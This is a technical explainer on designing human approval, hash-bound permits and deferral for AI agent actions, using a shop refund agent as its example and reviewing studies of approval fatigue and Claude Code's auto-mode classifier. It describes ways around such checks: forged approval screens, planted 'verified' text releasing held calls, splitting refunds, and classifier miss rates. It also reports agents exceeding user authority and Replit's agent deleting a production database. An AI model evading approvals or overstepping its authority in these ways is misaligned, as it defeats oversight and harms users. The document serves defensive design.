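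Next, the system shows the manager the exact action and its consequences. For the sofa, the screen might read:

```
Refund $2,400.00 to the card ending 0004
Order 5530: sofa, paid $2,400.00
Already refunded on this order: $0.00
Warehouse: return received
Requested by: support agent, for J. Ortiz
Effect: the shop cannot recall the money
Answer by: 15:00 today
```

The system should build this screen from the held call and the shop's own records, not from the agent's description. In the insurance example, a parser finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, the agent summarizes them as "one material issue", and the junior underwriter approves based on that summary. Errico also warns that attackers can forge approval prompts, or show the approver one action while a different one runs. An accurate screen lets the manager make a good decision, but the manager may still not read it carefully.

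When the manager answers, the system has to authenticate the manager and check that they are allowed to decide this request. Millstone and colleagues require a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. An approval link sent by email would fail this requirement if the agent could open the manager's inbox.

The system then records the answer. Errico's receipts include the approver's identity, the decision and the time. Bhadane and colleagues add the authority the approver claimed, the policy version, and a fingerprint of the decision record as displayed. The shop could later use that fingerprint to check whether the manager saw the amount the shop paid.

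If the manager agrees, the system evaluates the policy again and sends the refund once. If the deadline passes first, the request expires. In Millstone and colleagues' design, a late answer has no effect.

Errico requires a step-up call to wait for the approval decision. The request must go to configured approvers who can see the full context of the action, and the system must enforce a configurable time limit. He recommends denying the call if time runs out, but requires denial as the default only for deferred calls. A shop could therefore reasonably pass an unanswered request to a second manager. But if the system paid the refund after an hour without an answer, an attacker could submit the request when nobody was likely to respond, such as on a Sunday night.

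His four requirements do not include tying the approval to the exact call, limiting it to one use, or evaluating the policy again. A system could therefore meet them and still pay the wrong person after a genuine approval.

### Tying the approval to one call

Suppose the system records only "order 5530: approved". An agent under an attacker's influence could then submit the refund again with a different card. Approval binding prevents this. The system converts the call a into a standard form, N(a), and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the standard form changes:

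h = H(N(a))

It stores h with the approval and an expiry time e. Before a call a′ runs at time t, the system checks three things:

- H(N(a′)) = h, so the call matches the approved one.
- t ≤ e, so the approval has not expired.
- No earlier call has used the approval.

If the agent changes the recipient, the hash changes too (these hashes are invented and shortened):

```
Approved: refunds.create(order=5530, amount=2400, to=card_0004)  7c1e...
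Proposed: refunds.create(order=5530, amount=2400, to=card_9121)  b80f...
```

The approval doesn't cover the second call, so the system holds it and asks again.

The standard form matters because an agent can write the same call in several ways. Fatmi gives an example with three versions of one email, which differ in field order, an extra space and an empty metadata field. In standard form, all three produce the same hash, so an approval for one is valid for the others. But a standard form that ignores too much is dangerous. If it dropped a field that the email tool uses for extra recipients, approval to email one person would also cover those recipients.

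A hash also protects only the data it covers. The prototype released by Millstone and colleagues hashes a request's HTTP method, path, agent, policy version and body, but not its query parameters or headers. If the shop's payment service read the card from a query parameter, someone could change the card without changing the hash. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype demonstrates only how to hold a call, and it never sends the call after approval.

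A call can also contain a reference whose target changes. If the refund goes to `default_card`, the hash stays the same when the customer, or someone who has taken over the account, replaces that card. The system should look up the actual card before it computes the hash and shows the request to the manager.

The shop needs two time limits, one for the manager to answer and another for the system to act on an approval. For example, the manager might have until 15:00 to approve, and the refund might then have to start within ten minutes. Fatmi's permits can include the second limit as a validity window, and an operator can revoke an unused permit. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to run an action under an outdated policy.

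Fatmi's system enforces single use by marking a hash as consumed. It received one million copies of a request from 64 concurrent workers and executed none of them twice. However, if two legitimate requests have the same hash, the system may reject the second. A customer who returns two identical $600 chairs from one order might receive only one refund, so the call should include an item number.

Marking an approval as used does not guarantee that the money moves exactly once. If the payment provider makes the payment but the connection drops before it confirms, it is unclear whether the system should try again. Millstone et al. and Bhadane et al. both suggest an idempotency key, which is an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the provider can recognize a repeat.

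### A broad trigger and an exact approval

An exact approval is of little use if the agent can get the same result without asking. In one of Tallam's examples, company policy requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person an invitation containing the meeting's details. Tallam therefore attaches the approval rule to the capability that an action needs, not to the name of a tool. Here is how that might work at the shop:

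| The agent's call | Capability |
|---|---|
| `refunds.create(order=5530, amount=2400)` | Disburse value |
| `credits.apply(customer=118, amount=2400)` | Disburse value |
| `subscriptions.extend(customer=118, months=24)` | Disburse value |
| `email.send(to=partner, file=sales)` | Transmit outside the company |
| `calendar.invite(guest=partner, notes=sales)` | Transmit outside the company |

Tallam argues that an agent cannot avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small credits, because any action that disburses value triggers an escalation. Taken literally, this rule would also send the $40 refund for the broken mug to a manager. The shop could instead count all value disbursed on an order, through any tool, toward its $500 limit on refunds for that order. A $400 credit would then go through, but a later $200 refund on the same order would need approval.

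Someone also has to label each tool with its capabilities. The calendar example shows how easy it is to miss one, and the rule would not apply to a new gift-card tool that had no label. Millstone and colleagues address a similar problem, operations missing from their system's map of a tool, by requiring the system to deny those calls or the organization to govern them separately. That would be a sensible default for unlabelled tools too.

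A rule can require approval for every way of giving a customer money, but each approval permits only one call. After the manager approves the sofa refund, the agent still needs approval before giving a customer money again in that session.

### Approve, edit or reject

The manager may want to change the request, for example to refund only $2,100 because the sofa came back without its cushions. Tallam allows an approver to modify an action, while Millstone and colleagues require that an approval release only the call the approver reviewed. The shop can satisfy both by treating the edit as a new call. The system discards the original request, evaluates the $2,100 refund, shows the manager the final version and binds the approval to that version's hash.

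The shop should also limit what the manager may edit. A manager who could change both the amount and the card could create a payment that nobody else had requested or checked. The shop might let the manager lower the amount, but require a second person's approval to raise it or change the recipient.

If the manager rejects the refund, the agent needs a short reason, such as "return not yet inspected", so that it can tell the customer what happens next. The rejection also has to last. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' test cases, an agent asks again for an action the system has already denied. Matching the hash would stop an identical request, but a request for $2,399 instead of $2,400 would have a different hash. The shop should therefore also record the rejection against the order, so that any later request could go to the same manager with the earlier refusal on the screen.

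### Why an approval should not execute directly

The simplest implementation would send the refund as soon as the manager clicks "approve". In Fatmi's design, the approval instead becomes part of the system's state, and the policy engine evaluates the action again. In the notation used earlier, the refund runs only if:

π(a, C ∪ {approval}) = ALLOW

If a fraud service flags the account after the manager approves the refund, a rule against refunds to flagged accounts can still stop the payment. In Fatmi's example, the system first holds an email for approval, then denies it when evaluating it again under a stricter policy or in a changed state.

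For this to work, the shop has to change its existing rule, which steps up every call that would bring the refunds on an order above $500. Otherwise, the rule would step up the call again after the manager approved it. The rule should apply only when the context contains no valid approval for that call. The shop also needs a new rule that allows approved refunds. Without it, the sofa refund would reach the final rule, which denies everything else.

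Running the policy again shows whether the current rules allow the refund, but it may not show whether the manager's reasons still hold. Suppose the manager approved the refund because the warehouse had recorded the sofa as received, and the warehouse then corrects the record to "not received". If no rule depends on that record, the approval is still valid under the policy and the second evaluation allows the payment.

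Bhadane and colleagues address this by recording what each decision relied on. They distinguish between an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorized agent, and an allowance, which is the system's permission to act on it. The system stores a "read set" with each decision, containing the facts, policy versions and authority rules behind it. A log records later changes in order. If the decision was made at position k in the log and its read set is R, the allowance is still valid at position n only if:

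no event after k, up to and including n, changes anything in R

In one example, an agent approves an insurance claim for $4,800 under a rule that requires senior review for claims of $5,000 or more. A revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The loss is in the read set, so the allowance becomes invalid and the system sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Restoring the old estimate would not make the allowance valid again, because the change remains in the log.

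The component that makes the payment checks the allowance immediately before it acts. The system must run this check and send the payment as one step, so that no new event can come between them. The check cannot account for an event that has not reached the log, or for a relevant fact that nobody included in the read set.

### Evidence on outdated approvals

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases that they wrote themselves. Of these, 27 contained failures and 15 were clean. They compared it with a system that evaluated each proposal once and never checked again:

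| Result | Checked once | Checked again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals identified, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful external effects, out of 23 actions that should not have run by the end of the case | 15 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The new design held 14 of the 15 affected actions before they ran. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action was validly dispatched but before its external effect was complete, so the system had to compensate afterwards. The design made one unnecessary hold, on an action whose amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

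The difference in harmful effects is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real organization, because the authors wrote both the rules and the cases, and the comparison system was designed without a way to detect later changes. They acknowledge that a system that evaluates policy again just before execution, as Fatmi's does, could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. Two of the four authors have runctrl.ai addresses, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

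The share of proposals sent to a person rose from 12 to 33 percent. The increase would probably be smaller at a shop where few cases change while they wait, since change was common in the cases chosen for the study. Still, each voided approval may mean another request to the manager.

A second test shows why the choice of facts matters. In five cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events arrived while an allowance was pending. A version of the system that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and voided five allowances unnecessarily. The version with a selected read set did neither. For the sofa, the read set should include the warehouse record, the total already refunded, the fraud status and the manager's authority, but not the customer's newsletter preferences. The relevant facts were selected by hand, so the test doesn't show that a system could find them automatically.

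### Approving a plan instead of one call

Asking about every call separately can waste the manager's time. Suppose a lamp is faulty and the shop wants to refund 60 customers $600 each. The agent could submit the 60 calls as a list for the manager to approve together. The system would still compute a hash for each call and allow each to run once. If one customer's card changed, only that refund would need a new approval. Errico suggests researching batch approval of similar actions.

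A plan is harder to approve because some of its details may not exist yet. An agent might propose to inspect the photographs of a damaged sofa, calculate a refund, pay it and email the customer. Before the inspection, there is no amount to hash. The manager could approve limits instead:

```
Order: 5530
Recipient: card ending 0004
Amount: no more than $2,400
Number of payments: 1
Valid until: 17:00 today
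```

Approving the plan in advance lets the agent finish without another interruption, but it means the manager has accepted every amount up to $2,400, including amounts the photographs would not justify. For a payment, it is usually better to wait until the amount is known. Plan approval is better suited to steps the shop can easily undo, such as preparing a return label or drafting the email.

Reviewing the whole plan can also reveal problems that are hidden when each call is reviewed separately. In one of Tallam's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up my calendar". Cancelling one meeting may be harmless, but cancelling most of the week is probably not what the user wants. Tallam's system can send a plan to a person for approval if the plan would cancel more than a set number of meetings. Even after the person approves the plan, the system checks each change as the agent makes it,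 and cancelling a meeting with someone outside the company can trigger another request for approval.

### Standards for carrying the request

The shop's authorization system, the manager's login and the agent may come from different vendors. Several standards cover parts of the exchange between them.

OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask a login service to contact a person on a separate device. The shop's system could identify the manager, who would see a prompt on a phone. The application receives access tokens to present to other services if the manager agrees, or an error if the manager refuses or the request expires. The request can include a short message, but it may be too short for the order's history. The shop still has to choose the approver, and CIBA has no response that means "yes, but only $2,100".

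OAuth, a framework for giving applications limited access to services, has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that can carry more detail. Instead of asking for a broad permission such as "refunds", the application can describe one refund:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "5530",
  "amount": "2400.00",
  "recipient": "card_0004"
}
```

An application can include these details in a CIBA request too. The standard leaves most of the fields for each service to define, and the resulting token is not automatically limited to one use. Millstone and colleagues note that these mechanisms help when the authorization service has information about the agent's task and every service behind it can honor the result.

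In the OAuth step-up challenge, "step-up" means requiring a stronger or more recent web login. A service can reject a request and specify the login it requires, such as one within the last five minutes. The shop could use this to require a fresh login before the manager approves a refund. The login would establish the manager's identity, but not their consent to the payment.

These standards also leave the authorization decision to the shop. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) notes that many OAuth specifications leave the decision to issue a token to local policy. OAuth can therefore carry a request for a $2,400 refund without specifying whether a manager must approve it.

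AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, is standardizing how enforcement points request decisions from decision points. Voting on the final version of its main interface ran until 6 January 2026, according to the foundation's *Notice of Vote to Approve Proposed Authorization API 1 Final Specification*. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) extends that interface with a "requestable denial", in which the decision point denies the refund but indicates that the enforcement point may request access. The enforcement point receives a handle for tracking the request. After approval, the decision point evaluates the action again, so, as in Fatmi's design, approval alone does not let the call run.

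The approval profile is still a draft. OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that AuthZEN had adopted it as a working group draft, together with a profile for authorizing tools in the Model Context Protocol. Since June 2025, that protocol has had a more limited way to consult users, called elicitation. A tool server can send the user a question through the agent's application, and the user can accept, decline or cancel. The answer returns through the same application, so the server has no independent proof that a person gave it. For the sofa refund, the shop would do better to contact the manager through a separate channel such as CIBA. It would probably still have to write its own code to check the hash, enforce single use and detect changes to the facts behind the approval.

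## How well human approval works in practice

Binding an approval to one exact refund ensures that the shop pays only what the manager approved, but it doesn't help if the manager clicks "approve" without reading the screen.

Agent vendors still rely heavily on approval prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, collected up to April 2026. They searched preprints and the main conferences in security, computer systems, machine learning, software engineering and language processing from 2022 onwards. They reviewed the products using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they may have missed features that vendors don't describe. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the papers and products and agreed on categories. One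 then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

| Security mechanism | Papers | Products, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
| Approval at runtime | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 8 | 0 |
| A model that checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Separate tools can add human approval to an agent that lacks it. For example, mcp-guardian, which Wang and colleagues cite, is a proxy that prompts a person to approve or deny calls made through the Model Context Protocol.

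The basic choice in these products is to approve or reject one operation. Some also let the user stop the approval prompts, with an "always allow" button, a permission that lasts for the whole session, or automatic approval inside a sandbox. Permissions that have grown too wide are harder to narrow, and Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any way to do so.

They read too much into the counts when they treat the popularity of approval as a natural experiment in which 21 vendors independently learned that people are more reliable than models. The counts show what vendors offer, not whether approvers catch anything. The count of zero for model-based checking was also out of date almost at once. By early April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had tested a model that reviews actions in Claude Code, one of the 21 products.

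### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of their sessions, and experienced users give agents more freedom.

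It is tempting to conclude from a 97 percent acceptance rate that people have stopped reading. But most of an agent's requests are probably sound, and a careful approver should accept sound requests. If q is the share of requests that are harmful, and m and f are the approver's error rates from the cost rule, then:

acceptance rate = (1 − q)(1 − f) + qm

Very different approvers can have the same acceptance rate. Here are three invented ones, each answering 1,000 requests:

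| Approver | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Sound requests refused | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Careful but fallible | 10 | 8 | 22 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 10 | Usually 0 | About 30 | 97% |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. These figures show that users will say no to the agent, but they are weaker evidence that users neglect the permission prompts. A user may reject a sound plan to get a better one, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to improve.

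Reviewers' attention probably varies from one request to the next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on perceived risk, their trust in the agent, available time and tiredness. Measuring how many harmful requests they miss requires an experiment in which researchers know which requests are harmful.

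### Experiments with known mistakes

The largest such experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

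That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked faster from the start. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers with their own code at risk, and Anthropic was comparing people with a product it sells. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that a much more careful group could still miss most dangerous commands.

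People did better in a smaller study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In it, 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, six acceptable and six that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an unremarkable name, but several steps earlier it filled that file with the raw invoice rows. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, the volunteers stopped 45 percent of the forbidden actions.

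Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones.

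| Study | People | Unwanted requests per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

These rates don't measure quite the same thing. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, so the people who approved it may have wanted it rather than failed to notice it.

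The studies also differ in how often requests were bad. Volunteers who see a bad request every other time soon learn to look for one, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Approvers at work may go much longer without seeing one. If people become less watchful when bad requests are rare, as seems likely, the two smaller studies overestimate how well approvers would do at work, and Anthropic's result is the better guide despite its commercial origin. Anthropic's testers come close to the careless approver in the cost rule, who missed 90 percent of harmful calls.

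### How much review one agent creates

Suppose an agent makes 300 calls an hour, the policy escalates 5 percent of them, and a careful review takes two minutes. These are invented numbers:

300 × 0.05 × 2 minutes = 30 minutes of review per agent-hour

One full-time reviewer could then keep up with two such agents, so a company with 20 would need ten. If an agent has no other work while a call is on hold, an hour of its work also takes at least an hour and a half.

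Faster reviews would reduce the load, but a manager could not check an order's history and the warehouse record in eight seconds, which is about how long Yan's participants who approved every action spent on each one. At that speed, the 15 reviews would take two minutes in total.

Suppose that one call in 1,000 is harmful and that the policy escalates all of the harmful ones. One in every 50 requests the reviewer sees would then be harmful, or about one every three hours and 20 minutes of agent time. A reviewer who stops 13.6 percent of the harmful calls, as Anthropic's testers did, would spend about 12 hours on review for each one stopped. At 76 percent, the best result in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the figure would be a little over two hours.

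Escalating 1 percent of calls instead of 5 would cut the review work to six minutes per agent-hour, but this is worthwhile only if the calls that no longer reach a person are sound.

### Asking less often

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary, because the agent can do little damage outside it. Anthropic describes sandboxing in Claude Code as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The sandbox also has to block access to the systems it is meant to protect. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems. A sandbox also doesn't help with the sofa refund, because the customer has to receive real money.

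Grouped approvals reduce interruptions, as when a manager approves 60 lamp refunds as one list. They may also get more attention, if the 39 percent rejection rate for plans reflects closer reading. None of the three experiments compared grouped approvals with separate ones, so the results don't show whether a reviewer would spot one bad refund among the 60.

Remembered approvals save more effort but are easy to make too broad. Many Claude Code users with shell rules have allowed any command that starts with `python` or `node`. Both can run arbitrary code, so a rule that looks limited to one program permits almost anything.

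Yan tested a more deliberate kind of remembered decision by having one group of participants set standing rules before the simulated day began. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower.

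The group with standing rules blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60 percent for people who reviewed every action. Most of the difference came from the prompts, where participants approved 133 of 199 such actions. Perhaps having set the rules made people feel that the system had already screened whatever reached them. The study was not designed to test that explanation. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters separately, after the random assignment had ended.

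A system could also learn from a user's past answers to predict the next one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed users about what influences their permission decisions, as a basis for automating them. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 85.1 percent for the predictions. That figure alone is weak evidence of safety, because a program that approved everything would match 97 percent of Claude Code users' answers, and a system that perfectly predicted a careless user would repeat that user's mistakes.

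### Showing the approver more

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays, each with 20 volunteers. The first was a conventional prompt, and the second added the exact parameters of the call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the consequence in one sentence above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked that sentence to the steps that supported it and left the volunteer to judge whether the action broke the instructions.

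| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but it also slowed decisions and led volunteers to refuse a few more sound actions. The benefit of organizing the information is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden actions with the fourth display than with the third, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each display.

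The shop could easily apply the finding by adding a line to the manager's refund screen, such as "This would be the third large refund to this customer in a month". The line would have to be correct, because the approver is likely to rely on it. In the study, the researchers supplied correct statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested their automatic monitor separately, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

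A better display can also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but raised their false confidence. An attacker who can influence what the approver sees can mislead even an attentive approver.

### Letting a model review the calls

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model, called a classifier, that decides whether each call may run. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in this mode on every plan unless the settings specify another, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

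The classifier doesn't review calls that only read, calls that match a narrow rule set by the user, or edits to files inside the project. Everything else goes through a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. If that check flags a call, the classifier reasons about it before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

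A blocked call returns to the agent with a reason. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic first tested the classifier on its own employees' calls. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of sound calls and missed 6.6 percent of "overeager" ones, in which the agent did more than the user had authorized. Adding the second check reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. An agent that makes 300 sound calls an hour would have about one blocked by mistake instead of 25. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

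Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous call, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't necessarily authorize overwriting the project's history.

Ji and colleagues focused on such cases. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not, and checked whether each of 253 actions was correctly allowed or blocked. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which were not sent to the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier allowed 70.3 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones.

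Anthropic's later tests are more favourable. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

| Test | Who measured it | Harmful calls missed | Sound calls blocked |
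|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, through a vendor | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 7% | Not reported |

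The only test here that Anthropic neither ran nor took part in gave by far the worst result. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and tested a version from before the August changes, so 81 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But the result shows that a low error rate on obvious dangers is weak evidence of a low error rate when the scope of the user's consent is unclear.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because on average only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an independent researcher later got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts.

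Anthropic studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Wang and colleagues object to leaving such decisions to a model, because only the user knows what the user wants and a request rarely spells it out. Ji and colleagues' results support them on that point. But users can apply that knowledge only if they read the approval prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

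A model can also select which actions a person reviews, but the person won't necessarily make better decisions. In one group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action.

For the shop, a model reviewer would be most useful on the many small calls that nobody has time to read. It could not replace the manager on the $2,400 sofa refund, because the shop wants someone to accept responsibility for the payment, which a model has no authority to do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The manager is more likely to read the refund request properly if it is one of three that day than if it is the fiftieth.

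## Deferring an action until more is known

The sofa refund needs a person's consent, so the system steps it up to a manager, whose screen shows everything the decision depends on. In the payout change, a customer wants refunds paid into a new bank account, and the shop has asked a verification service whether the customer owns it. Until the service answers, a manager could only guess, so the system defers the change.

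A policy author can choose between the two by naming the event that would end the wait. The refund is waiting for an answer from the manager, and the payout change is waiting for a result from the verification service. If the policy author cannot name any event, deferring the action will only postpone a denial.

### What triggers a deferral

The three triggers that Errico sets for deferral need different remedies:

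| Trigger | Example at the shop | What could end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A rule needs a fact that the session context does not contain | The ownership check is pending | The result arrives |
| Rules with the same priority conflict | One rule denies a refund and another steps it up | Someone corrects the policy |
| The system's confidence is below its threshold | A customer writes "sort out my account" and the agent tries to close it | The customer explains the request |

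A system has something definite to wait for only when a fact is missing, so Bhadane and colleagues use separate decisions for different kinds of doubt. The `require_evidence` decision lists the missing facts, such as a signed statement of a property's value that an insurer needs before accepting the risk. The `pause` decision is for cases where it is unclear which version of a policy applies. If the doubt is about the agent's own assessment, their system sends irreversible actions to a reviewer and may let reversible ones run under monitoring. This division is more useful than a single "defer" because it shows who has to act next.

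The system can also handle a missing fact by assuming the worst. Errico requires it to treat a file as having the highest level of sensitivity if no label or rule classifies it. An agent that tried to email such a file to an outsider would then probably get an immediate denial. But Errico also lists "sending datasets with unverified sensitivity" as a case for deferral. The two instructions are compatible only if the policy can distinguish a file that nobody has classified from one that somebody is checking, because waiting makes sense only for the latter.

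### The payout change from start to finish

The enforcement point stores the agent's call with the information needed to finish it later:

```
Call: payouts.change(customer=118, account=acct_77)
Requested by: support agent, for customer 118
Waiting for: ownership check 9021
Accepted source: bank verification service
Decide by: 18:00 tomorrow
If time runs out: deny
```

*AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that coordinates groups of agents and keeps a similar record of the original request, the expected respondent, the unanswered questions and the context for continuing. Tallam also saves an idempotency token and a checkpoint from just before the call.

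Without the "accepted source" line, any text saying "account verified" could end the wait, so an attacker could release the call by planting that text in a tool's output.

The call then moves through these states:

| State | What happens | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | The system stores the call, writes a receipt and tells the agent that the change is pending | Waiting |
| Waiting | Nothing reaches the payout system | Re-evaluation or timeout |
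| Re-evaluated | The policy runs again on the stored call, with the result added | Allowed, denied or escalated |
| Allowed | The customer owns the account, and the change runs once | Closed |
| Denied | Someone else owns the account | Closed |
| Escalated | The name matches only partly, so the fraud team decides | Allowed or denied |
| Timed out | No result has arrived by the deadline | Denied by default |

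Like an approval, the arrival of a fact triggers a new evaluation but does not itself release the call. Fatmi points out that the system can evaluate the stored call directly, so the agent does not have to reason through the task again. Fatmi also advises having another component record the result of any lookup before the evaluation, rather than letting the decision engine look up facts during it, so that the same inputs always give the same decision.

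Errico also allows a deferral to end when the system applies "safe constraints" to the action. The shop might add the new account immediately but block payments to it until the check finishes. This would be a modified call, so the conditions for a safe modification would apply.

When the deferral ends, the system must write a second receipt with the final decision. The record must include why the system deferred the call, and how and when the deferral ended. With only the first receipt, an auditor would see that the system held a payout change and that the account later changed, but not what connected the two.

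A result may arrive just as the deadline passes. To handle this, Bhadane and colleagues record expiries in the same ordered log as other events. The system uses the result if it appears in the log before the expiry. Otherwise the denial stands, but the shop can keep the result and use it to answer the customer's next request without another wait.

### Calls that depend on a held call

Suppose the customer also wants a refund for a returned lamp paid into the new account, news of a missing parcel, and an email confirming the refund. The agent proposes four calls:

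| | Call | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `payouts.change(customer=118, account=acct_77)` | The ownership check | Deferred |
| 2 | `refunds.create(order=5541, amount=300, to=payout_account)` | Call 1 | Deferred |
| 3 | `parcels.track(order=5560)` | Nothing | Runs |
| 4 | `email.send(to=customer, text="We have refunded your lamp")` | Call 2 | Deferred |

Errico requires the system to defer a call that depends on a deferred one, and recommends letting independent calls proceed. A system that also deferred the parcel search would meet his mandatory requirements, but the customer would wait a day for news the agent could give in seconds.

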